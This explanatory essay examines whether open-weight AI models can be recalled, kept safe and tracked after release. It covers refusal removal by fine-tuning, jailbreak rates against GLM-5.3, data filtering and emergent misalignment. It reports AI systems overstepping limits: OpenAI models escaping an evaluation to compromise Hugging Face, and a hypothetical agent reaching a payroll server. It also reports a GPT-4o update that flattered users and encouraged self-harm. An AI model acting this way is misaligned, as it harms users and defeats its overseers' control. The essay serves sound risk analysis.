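# Whether open-weight AI models can be kept within bounds, predicted and tracked after release

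## What a released model is, and what it means for it to leave its boundaries

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a current language model, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. People who download the weights can run the model on their own hardware, alter it and pass it on without telling the developer, the organisation that trained and first released it.

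In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Hedlin (2026) in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Hedlin counts most of the capable open-weight models as Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers the same month not to prohibit open weights. This policy dispute raises the older question of whether a developer who publishes weights can still keep the model within any limits, or even find out what happens to it.

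### Hosted, open-weight and open-source models

To get an answer from a file of weights, a computer also needs the architecture, which is the code that specifies the model's layers and how they connect, and inference code, which loads the weights and runs an input through them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that outsiders can easily write their own inference code, which need not match the developer's. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture therefore effectively has the model.

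Most people use a hosted model, where a company keeps the weights on its servers and users send inputs through a web page or an API, an interface that lets other software call the model. According to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), the host can monitor requests, limit their rate, check who users are and block them at any time. An open-weight model can also be hosted, since any company may run a downloaded copy and sell access to it. In that case the company, rather than the developer, can monitor the customers.

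"Open source" means more than open weights. The Open Source Initiative, the organisation behind the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It requires developers to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The terms must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose.

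| | Hosted, with closed weights | Open-weight | Open source in the strict sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders receive | Outputs only | The weights, and what they need to run them | Weights, full code, detailed data information |
| Who can observe use | The host | Whoever runs each copy | Whoever runs each copy |
| Who can alter the weights | The developer, and customers if it sells fine-tuning | Anyone with suitable hardware | Anyone with suitable hardware |
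| Who can rebuild the model from different data | The developer | The developer | Anyone with enough computing power |

Many models called "open source" do not meet that standard. Meta used the term for Llama 2 in 2023, although its licence prohibited commercial use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users and the training of other language models on Llama 2's outputs. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes that open weights do not necessarily come with the training data or unrestricted rights to modify and redistribute. Seger and colleagues use "open-source" loosely, for any model whose architecture and weights are public, as does much of the older literature.

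An organisation that has only a model's weights can train the model further but, as *Project Greenhouse* (2026) explains, may lack what it needs to rebuild the model from a different mixture of data or to change the original training objective. This gives the developer's boundaries little protection, because training a model to stop refusing requests takes the weights and some data, but no knowledge of how the developer made it.

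### How one model becomes another

A derivative is a model made from another model's weights. The most common method is fine-tuning, which continues training a finished model on new data and so changes its weights, usually by small amounts. Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes far more memory than running it. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, needs 3.25 terabytes of memory for full fine-tuning, compared with about 0.8 terabytes to load and run it.

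Training an adapter takes far fewer resources than retraining all of a model's weights. The modifier (the person or organisation that alters a released model) leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional numbers. In the best-known method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the modifier might start with a table of weights *W* that has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and train two thin tables, *B* with 8 columns and *A* with 8 rows. The model then runs with *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. The modifier trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. The adapter is a small file that people can share separately, but it only works with the model it belongs to.

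Merging combines the weights of two or more models. The simplest method takes a weighted average of the models' corresponding numbers, so it requires matching architectures, but it needs no new data and very little computing power. Because a merged model derives from more than one model, it complicates any record of which models came from which.

Compression makes a model cheaper to run. Quantization stores each weight with less precision; using 8 bits per weight instead of 16 reduces the memory Llama 3.1 405B needs from 810 gigabytes to 405. Pruning removes some weights. Either method can reduce the model's performance.

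Distillation means training one model to imitate another by using the second model's outputs as training data. No weights pass between them, so a distilled model is not a derivative in the sense above. Distillation works on closed models as well as open ones, so keeping weights closed does not prevent others from training an imitation without permission. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models closed, called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation" in a July 2026 post on the company's position on open weights.

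All these methods can be applied on top of one another, and a different person may carry out each step. A compressed merge of two fine-tuned models, one of which was already a merge, is not unusual.

### Three kinds of boundary

People use "out of control" to describe quite different events involving released models, which differ in the limit that was meant to hold. The first limit is permitted use, which the developer sets out in the model's licence. The second is trained behaviour, above all refusals, the model's learned tendency to decline certain requests. Filters that check inputs and outputs enforce this same limit from outside the weights, and the term "safeguard" covers both trained behaviour and filters. The third is containment, which concerns where the model runs and which files, networks and accounts it can reach while running.

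These boundaries can fail one at a time. Suppose a company downloads a model whose licence allows only research, and sells a translation service that runs on it. The company has broken the licence, but the other boundaries hold. It has not changed the weights and keeps them on a well-guarded server. The model still refuses everything it refused before, and it can access only the text that customers send.

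Now suppose that a poison-control centre downloads a model under a licence that allows any use and any change. The model declines to discuss lethal doses, so the centre's engineers fine-tune it on toxicology records until it answers. They run it on a machine without a network connection. The licence is intact, and so is the containment, but a refusal that the developer trained in has gone. (It is hard to call this a harm. Crossing a boundary and doing damage are separate matters.)

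A containment failure could occur at an accounting firm that runs an unaltered model as an agent, meaning with software that lets the model take actions such as opening files and logging in to systems. The firm wants to confine the agent to one folder, but someone has set the permissions wrongly, and the agent logs in to the payroll server while searching for a missing invoice. The licence covers the firm's use, and the model's refusal training hasn't failed, because developers don't train models to refuse to look for invoices.

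Only the accounting firm's model actually escaped; the translation company's and the poison centre's weights stayed where their holders had put them. Saying that a model "escaped" its licence or its training is an unhelpful metaphor, because it draws attention to the file, which did nothing, instead of to the managers and engineers who acted.

A model can literally escape even if its weights are not open. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models got past the restrictions of an internal evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a website where people publish and download models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. People can also leak a model's weights without the model running. Meta gave the weights of the first LLaMA only to selected researchers, and somebody leaked them within about a week.

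A developer who publishes a model's weights deliberately gives up all control over where they are kept. From then on, the only containment for each copy is what its operator (whoever runs that copy, altered or not) sets up.

### The argument that release ends control

In its simplest form the argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can recall the copies of a released model.
2. Anyone who has a copy can alter it, safeguards included.
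3. Nobody can foresee what the alterations will do.
4. Nobody can track who altered which copy, or where the results run.

Therefore the boundaries that the developer intended do not hold.

Seger and colleagues made all four points in 2023, when they compared open release with access through an API. They wrote that release has no "undo" function and that developers cannot make users install a corrected version. Some users have a reason not to install one, since safety updates often remove abilities. Users can also get round the safeguards, and no method known at the time reliably prevented this. Anyone with the skill and hardware can fine-tune the model without oversight, so safe behaviour in tests before release may not last, and the model may come to behave in ways those tests could not cover. Tracking is difficult because weights fit in files, usually under 256 gigabytes at the time, that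 people can share "easily and untraceably". Licence breaches are also hard to trace, and licences are hard to enforce.

They argued only that some highly capable models of the near future would be too risky to release openly, at least at first, which is a narrower claim than the slogan that open weights are uncontrollable. They thought the models of 2023 arguably fell short of the threshold for the most extreme risks. They conceded in a footnote that nobody can be sure of having seen the full range of a closed model's behaviour either, so the foresight premise describes a difference of degree between open and closed models.

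In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, reported on powerful models with widely available weights, as a presidential order required. The report's *Background* chapter describes three ways the developer loses control. Users can customise the model beyond what the developer had in mind, the developer can neither withdraw access nor moderate use, and people can run the model on machines of their own choosing, which makes misuse harder to observe. A website may take the weights down, but those who already have them can share them by other routes. The French company Mistral AI, for example, first released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

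NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter adds that altered versions can spread without the developer's knowledge. NTIA also wrote that alterations may be difficult to monitor, oversee and control "unless the individual uploads the modified model ...", an exception that later versions of the argument tend to drop. The exception matters little if hardly any modifiers do that, but it casts doubt on premise 4 if most do. NTIA's "may be difficult" is also a weaker claim than "nobody can".

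Later authors make the same argument with varying strength. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains the problem of foresight in terms of testing. A developer tests model *A*, which passes. Others then produce derivatives *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, some of which would have failed, and no mechanism exists for testing them before people use them. The gap between the tested model and the ones in use grows with every generation. The same paper holds that a provider can detect and stop a harmful fine-tune made through its own API, but that nobody can do either with open weights. That seems right about stopping one, but the claim about detection overlooks NTIA's exception.

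*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) is more careful. It says that people can modify these models arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly, but it calls tracking their spread and use "difficult" and treats this as a research problem. Amodei's post similarly says that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open-weight models or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw the weights. He nevertheless rejects a ban and asks for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. His company competes with free models, which is a reason to read him with some care, although his position is less self-serving than a ban would be. It is also hard to reconcile with premise 3, because tests before release are worth having only if they reveal something about what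 people will later turn the model into.

### Which premises each boundary needs

The four premises do not bear equally on every boundary, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as a package.

The premises about recall and alteration are enough to show that the boundary fails when someone removes a model's refusals deliberately. If the copies stay out and their holders can retrain them, anyone with the means can have the model without its refusals. A complete register of those people would not restore the refusals. Foresight would not help either, since people who remove refusals deliberately, like the engineers at the poison-control centre, know what they want. Premise 3 is needed to claim that the boundary also fails for people who modify a model without trying to remove anything. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning for benign purposes can also bring out harmful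 behaviour, so a school that trains a model on its own exercise sheets might weaken the safeguards without noticing.

A licence differs because it never physically prevented anything. It works when the licensor can find a breach and act on it, so enforcement depends almost entirely on tracking. The translation company can keep running its service as long as nobody connects the service with the model. Even when a breach is found, the remedy is incomplete because the model can't be recalled. A court can stop one company, but every other copy stays in circulation. Alteration and foresight don't matter in this case, since the company changed nothing. Seger and colleagues observe that people who intend serious harm will not worry about breaking a licence, so even very good tracking can at most help to catch them.

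The argument proves less about containment than it seems to. The release ended the developer's limit on where the weights are kept, so the model can no longer break that limit. Whether a model escapes an *operator's* server depends on that server and on the model's abilities, and none of the four premises concerns either. The argument would need a fifth premise, that a running model can get past its operator's controls. Premise 3 gives that some indirect support, because an operator is less able to predict how a derivative of unknown origin will act. Premise 4 becomes relevant only after a model has escaped, when someone has to find the copy.

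Saying that boundaries "do not hold" can also mean either that a determined person will always find a way past them or that they make no difference to anybody. The arguments above establish at most the first, weaker claim. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), platforms such as Hugging Face can remove models, which creates a significant barrier for many casual malicious users even though copies survive elsewhere. How reassuring this is depends on whether the harm in question requires many people or only one.

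### The reply: tracking is partly possible

Critics of the argument can grant that copies are out for good and that modifiers can change them. Their target is premise 4. In the same form, the counter-position is:

- (4a) Many modifiers publish what they make, on sites that keep a public record of it.
- (4b) A derivative retains traces of its parent, so a test on the model can reveal its descent even where the modifier conceals it.
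- (4c) Large models need hardware that few places have, so much of their use passes through a limited number of data centres.

Premise 4 is therefore false, or true only of some derivatives and some uses. A boundary that depends on tracking can hold to the extent that the premise is false.

The claim about publication generalizes NTIA's exception, and some of the evidence for it comes from its opponents. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites the millions of models in public repositories, many of them derived from a comparatively small number of originals, as a sign of how fast releases proliferate. But people can count these models because they are public. Even people who remove a model's refusals often publish the result. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", the usual name for one way of removing refusals.

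GitHub, which hosts software and models, told NTIA that even public files are obscure by default, and that a model becomes widely available only through platforms where people can find it. Someone who modifies a model and wants others to use it therefore has to make it visible, but someone who wants to do harm with it alone has no reason to upload it. Seger and colleagues note that in some fields a handful of runs might be enough to do serious damage, for instance by finding one critical vulnerability in a piece of infrastructure.

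A claim that one model descends from another relies on two kinds of evidence. The first is a watermark, which somebody deliberately places in a model or its outputs to recognise it later. The second is any trace left by the parent model's training, which testers can look for with a provenance test, a statistical test of descent. The test is white-box if the tester has the weights and black-box if the tester sees only outputs. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists watermarks and fingerprints among the emerging ways to trace derivatives to their source, but finds them harder to maintain in open-weight models than behind an API. It considers methods for monitoring models after release underdeveloped, and recommends monitoring publicly hosted derivatives and sharing early warnings across the field, but acknowledges that these measures do not close the gap in visibility.

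NTIA expected large and heavily used models to run in commercial data centres more often than small or rarely used ones. Cost estimates by Solaiman and colleagues support this expectation. Even in its compressed 8-bit form, Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which at about $25,000 each come to about $200,000, excluding the server. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights but thinks export controls can still work if they apply at the right chokepoints.

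Model size is less of a barrier than these figures suggest. Some open-weight models are small enough for a personal device. Solaiman and colleagues mention a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion weights, that runs on a personal computer. Compression keeps reducing the hardware that models need. Renting processors is also cheap, and Seger and colleagues put the cost for the largest Llama 2 at about $4 an hour. Renting at least leaves the provider with a customer record, which doesn't happen when someone runs a model on their own laptop.

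These three replies answer different questions, and "tracking" in premise 4 covers four: which derivatives exist, what each one descends from (its lineage), where it runs, and who is responsible for what it does. Answering one often leaves the others open. If someone posts a fine-tuned model on a model hub under a pseudonym and names its parent in the description, anyone can see that the model exists and, if the description is accurate, what it descends from. But the page does not show who runs the thousand copies that people have downloaded. A cloud company knows which customer is paying for eight processors but may have no idea what model is on them. An investigator who has only a fraudulent e-mail has neither the model that wrote it nor the machine it ran on.

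Responsibility is the hardest of the four because it is only partly a matter of fact. Attribution means tracing a model, an output or a harm to a source model or to a person, which are separate tasks. Casper and colleagues say accountability is difficult to determine partly because open-weight models are the product of many stages of modification and redistribution, often across several countries. Even with a complete record of a model's origins and modifications, a court would still have to decide whether the fault lay with the developer who released it, the person who fine-tuned it, the company that ran it or the customer who typed the request.

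## Whether a release can be taken back and its safeguards made to last

Under the first two premises, on recall and alteration, a developer may still be able to slow a model's spread or delay the point at which recall becomes impossible. A safeguard that people can remove in principle might also take more money or effort to remove than most of them would spend.

### Recalling a model

Casper and colleagues illustrate the first premise with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Every request to GPT-4o went through OpenAI's own service, so the company could return everybody to the previous version at once, and it did. The other model, gpt-oss-120b, is open-weight, and people were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If evaluators had found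 the same fault in that model, OpenAI could not have reversed the release.

Going back to the old GPT-4o did nothing about conversations that had already taken place. The host of a closed model can stop a harm from continuing, which the developer of an open one can't do. This helps a lot when damage builds up gradually over many conversations, as it does with excessive flattery, but much less if a model has already helped one person plan an attack.

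The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that a developer can still slow a released model's spread by halting downloads. The developer can also offer a safer replacement, so that the old model goes out of use sooner.

Both measures work best on people with no special reason to want the old model. Replacement depends on users switching to newer models because they are better, and better models come out often. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, but Z.ai announced a successor within two months. The successor was also much better at attacking software, so this replacement cannot have made anyone safer.

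How much the risk falls as a model becomes outdated also depends on the type of danger. An old model that finds software flaws becomes less useful to attackers as companies fix those flaws, but instructions for making a poison don't go out of date in the same way.

Users also benefit from the fact that a release can't be taken back. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI says open weights carry "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" but counts among their benefits that a provider can't change or shut down a model its users depend on. A hospital that has built its record-keeping around a downloaded model, for example, would see a working recall mechanism as a threat. The risk and the benefit can't be separated, because both result from the developer's inability to reach the copies.

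### Releasing in stages

If a model cannot be recalled once released, the developer's best chance to find problems is beforehand. In a staged release, the developer first gives access to a small group, perhaps through an API or under an agreement with selected testers, then widens the group while watching how people use the model. It publishes the weights last, and until then it can repair the model, change its plans or decide against open release. AISI adds that developers can check who their early users are and grant access selectively.

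One weakness is that people who can reach a model only through an API can't do everything that people who have the weights can. A developer can narrow the difference by letting early users fine-tune the model on its servers. Casper and colleagues note that a developer doing this would typically not want to restrict the training data, since the purpose is to observe realistic misuse while that is still possible. Companies that sell fine-tuning of closed models, by contrast, try to block harmful data. Even with fine-tuning, what a few hundred testers try in a few weeks is a small sample of what the public will try.

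The other weakness is that the last stage is as final as any other open release. Staging delays that release, and the value of the delay depends partly on competitors. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the closed models' lead in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. While the lead lasts, the closed-model companies can restrict who uses a new skill, and defenders can prepare. No single open-weight developer controls how long the lead lasts, because one that holds a model back for half a year may find that another has published a similar one in the meantime.

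Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged release in the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, though developers may do more than they report.

They also discuss designs in which the developer doesn't release the complete model. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. In a split deployment, the developer keeps some of the layers on its own servers and the user's computer runs the rest. The user's computer sends its intermediate numbers to the developer and gets a result back. If something goes wrong, the developer can turn off its layers, leaving the user with only part of a model. This makes recall possible, but only because the model isn't open-weight in the usual sense.

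Splitting a model slows it down, however, because a language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires another exchange between the two computers. Attackers can also try to reconstruct the missing layers, or train substitutes for them by distillation. Casper and colleagues report that reconstruction is easy when both the model and the hidden part are small. Researchers do not yet understand well how much harder it becomes as the model grows or the developer withholds a larger share. A developer could therefore withhold too little to prevent attackers from rebuilding the whole model.

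Two related ideas are further from practical use. Hardware locking ties a model to certified, secure machines, which few people own. Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, would let a developer publish an encrypted model that only the developer could prepare inputs for. Existing tools for this kind of encryption handle models with tens of millions of weights, while gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion.

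### Removing trained refusals

Anyone who runs a model can leave out the filters around it. AISI still considers filters worth releasing with the weights, because they protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and companies can build them into their products. Refusal behavior is trained into the weights, so nobody can simply leave it out, but removing it takes little more effort than leaving out a filter.

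Researchers often measure a safeguard's durability by how many steps of fine-tuning it withstands. Each step trains the model on a small batch of examples and adjusts its weights slightly. Casper and colleagues report that the leading methods for training a model to refuse requests, or for suppressing knowledge it has already acquired, have consistently failed within dozens of steps. Inventors of methods meant to resist tampering often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other teams attacked these methods, the best lasted only several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

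The gap between what inventors report and what other teams find is a good reason to discount durability claims that only the inventors have tested. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so developers can at best make removal laborious, which it currently is not. In a Financial Times investigation from May 2026, published in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, reporters removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about poisons that the original had refused to answer.

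Many people now do the same and publish the results. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report also from May 2026, reports more than 6,000 altered models on Hugging Face, compared with about 600 in 2024. The figure covers only one method of removing refusals, but researchers at a consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security found that this method now accounts for most altered models. The later CBS News count of more than 8,000 covers the same method. Both counts may include the same altered model several times in different compressed forms, so they don't show the number of distinct alterations.

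The download figures are less reliable. The developer of one removal tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. He has an obvious interest in reporting a large number, and one person can download the same file many times.

No one knows how many of these downloads lead to harm. NPR's evidence is anecdotal. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" model, and a user of a cybercrime forum wanted help with scam calls. NPR also describes legitimate uses, such as security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. Premise 2 doesn't depend on what the models are used for. The counts show that removing refusals has become routine, and that people who can't do it themselves can download a model with the refusals already removed.

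### Leaving the knowledge out

Refusals are easy to remove because the training that produces them leaves the model's knowledge largely in place. A model that refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen may still hold the explanation in its weights, so fine-tuning only has to remove the refusal. This suggests a different safeguard, in which the developer removes the relevant documents before training begins. The model then never learns the explanation, and removing its refusals produces nothing useful.

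In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a collaboration between AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, O'Brien and colleagues used a multi-stage filter to remove knowledge relevant to biological threats from training data. They trained models on what remained, then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on harmful material. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtered models resisted thousands of steps of this fine-tuning, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. AISI reports a more than tenfold advantage over defences added after training, with no significant loss of performance in other areas.

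The difference comes from how models learn. They acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase in which they learn from trillions of tokens of text. Fine-tuning can quickly change which parts of that knowledge a model uses. Adding a body of knowledge that the model never had takes more work, because the modifier has to find suitable documents, recognise which ones matter and train on them for long enough. Methods that try to delete knowledge after training seem to fall between these two cases. A few dozen training steps can bring the knowledge back, which suggests that these methods mostly hide it.

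This is the best evidence against a strong reading of premise 2, but most of it comes from the people who developed the method. O'Brien is the second author of Casper and colleagues' paper, and AISI was describing its own joint project. The developers are candid about the method's limits, and Casper and colleagues cite a second group that also reported resistance to thousands of steps. But given the record of tamper-resistant methods under outside attack, someone with no stake in the tenfold figure needs to test it.

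However, Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues (2025) found filtering ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which had dangerous material removed from their training data. Casper and colleagues interpret the conflicting results to mean that success may depend on details of how a developer filters. This is hard to check because developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to do it. Larger models may also learn more from each example, in which case a few missed documents would do more to undermine the filter, but Casper and colleagues leave that question open.

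Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If so, the main obstacle is getting the data, and nobody has established how hard that is. The developer was able to collect the text that the filtered documents came from, so much of it is presumably available to others, but picking out the right documents takes some knowledge of the subject. Filtering would then do most to hold back people without expertise, who are also the people a knowledgeable model would help most.

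Even a model that never learned a subject can use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included the answer, for example in a textbook or a scientific paper. Many models can now search the web for such material. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. The same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

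Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago raised a related objection in the Financial Times. He said a model that has never seen dangerous material might be "naive" and fail to notice when someone is using it maliciously. This matters little when the model lacks the knowledge to answer. It matters more when the user supplies the dangerous material, because a model that recognised the subject might have refused, provided nobody had removed its refusals.

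Filtering also works much better for some subjects than for others. Casper and colleagues report that it builds more durable safeguards when it removes material on a whole scientific or engineering domain, but not when it targets narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues' filter also discarded many harmless documents, which may be too great a loss for a developer who wants a model for biologists. Developers have to decide to filter before training, and if they later find that the filter failed, they may have to train the model again from the start. Filtering also does nothing about the models that people have already downloaded.

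Skills that serve both attack and defence are the hardest case for filtering. A security engineer fixing flaws in a program and an intruder exploiting them need much of the same knowledge, and much of it is ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones. They also ask whether a model might develop dangerous abilities from data that any reasonable filter would approve.

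### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai faced a decision about such measures in August 2026, when it had a new model, GLM-5.3, that was unusually good at attacking software. On 14 August the company announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This was a short staged release, in which only selected security partners could use the model at first, in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) points out that Z.ai's restriction was temporary, while OpenAI and Anthropic permanently restrict their most capable models for such work by requiring organisations to register.

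The same article gives the licence as MIT, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the material. But it puts the model's size at 320 billion weights, while Z.ai's own model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), lists 753 billion, so the article's details call for some caution.

Data filtering could hardly have prevented the new abilities. According to the model card, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Z.ai reports that on one set of 869 tasks that involved writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), GLM-5.3 solved 105 within a two-hour limit, and GLM-5.2 solved 29. Z.ai describes the cyber ability as "emergent" and writes that it developed faster than the company expected. But Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled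 environments. Both accounts may be true, if practice at finding flaws also taught the model to exploit them. Either way, Z.ai wanted at least part of the skill and advertised it, whereas filtering is a safeguard for developers who are willing to do without an ability.

Within three days of the release, other people had posted compressed versions of the model, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. By 2 September, one set had 74,544 downloads. A few days later, the model card listed 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones, along with 410,074 downloads of the original in the previous month. Most of the people involved were probably just trying to run the model. But if Z.ai had tried to recall it on 2 September by deleting its own page, the compressed versions would have stayed up on other people's pages.

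Three organisations have since assessed GLM-5.3. The US institute CAISI published its findings on 17 September. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber tasks and put it about four months behind the leading American systems.

Anthropic followed on 29 September with a more detailed and more alarming account, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards". They got past its refusals in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on which simple technique they used. They also altered the model's weights. The official release had refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, but the altered version refused 6%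 of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that the altered model could still do most of its normal work. If premise 2 is true, we would expect such an alteration to remove most refusals while leaving most of the model's skills intact.

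Kumari reports that in a test on flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model from Anthropic, did so in 56. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, combined two known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 in fees.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these conclusions, especially since it is considering a stock market flotation, as Tom's Hardware notes. Its finding that the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models deserves the most caution, because the company was testing its own product against a rival's. Tom's Hardware also objects that most individuals couldn't run the full-sized altered model at a useful speed, because that takes an enormous amount of computing power.

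The findings about GLM-5.3 itself have outside support. CAISI reached a similar view of its abilities, although a US government body is not a fully neutral judge of a Chinese model either. Irregular, a security company, ran the official release through 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of the tasks and completed three of the attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. This seems inconsistent with the refusal rate that Tom's Hardware gives for the unaltered model. The most likely explanation is that the tests used different kinds of request, since a model may decline a plainly harmful question and still carry out a technical task in a simulated network. If so, an attacker might not need to remove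 the refusals.

In other tests by Irregular, researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had memorised in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined, so results like these may overstate how well it would do on software it had never seen.

It is difficult to judge what Z.ai's two-week delay achieved, because the model card gives detailed benchmark scores but no results from the safety evaluation. The delay did not produce lasting refusals, and the evidence about fine-tuning suggests that no delay of that length could have. It may have helped defenders, since the partners could look for flaws in their own software before attackers had the weights. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview had a similar purpose and began about five months before its September assessment. Fasano and colleagues write that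 defenders used that model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They also acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems. For anyone outside Anthropic's programme, GLM-5.3's open weights may be easier to get than access to Mythos Preview.

Z.ai could still have acted on its partners' findings during those two weeks. CAISI and Anthropic published theirs after the weights were out, when no one could recall the copies. With GLM-5.2, too, CAISI had completed its assessment 22 days after the release.

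## Whether later modifications can be predicted

According to premise 3, nobody can predict how modifications will affect a released model. A developer might fail to predict who will modify the model and why, how a particular modification will change its behaviour, or how much the unmodified weights will be able to do with later tools, data and agent software.

### Who will modify a model, and why

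Developers can predict some of the ways people will modify their models, even without knowing who will do it. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, people soon published versions with the refusals removed, as they had with earlier models. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report hundreds of these gpt-oss versions in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Some malicious uses are also well known. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, and that researchers have found language models fine-tuned for malicious tasks.

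One can also predict that such attempts will succeed. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that a team from the university and the security research group FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and could modify every one to get past its protections.

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know that somebody will remove its refusals, but not who. The person's identity matters later, if someone has to investigate a harm. Modifications for unusual purposes are harder to predict, because the record of past modifications contains only what people have already thought of and chosen to publish.

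### Narrow training with broad effects

Premise 3 has better support where fine-tuning changes behaviour that the modifier wasn't thinking about. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. Afterwards the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes answers that told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and argued for eradicating humans. When training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

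According to Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), emergent misalignment didn't arise when Betley and colleagues trained on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational. The second control suggests that flawed code alone is not the cause, and that the apparent intention behind it matters. Some other researchers think fine-tuning strengthens a malicious "persona" the model already has, while others look for the cause in the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause an open question.

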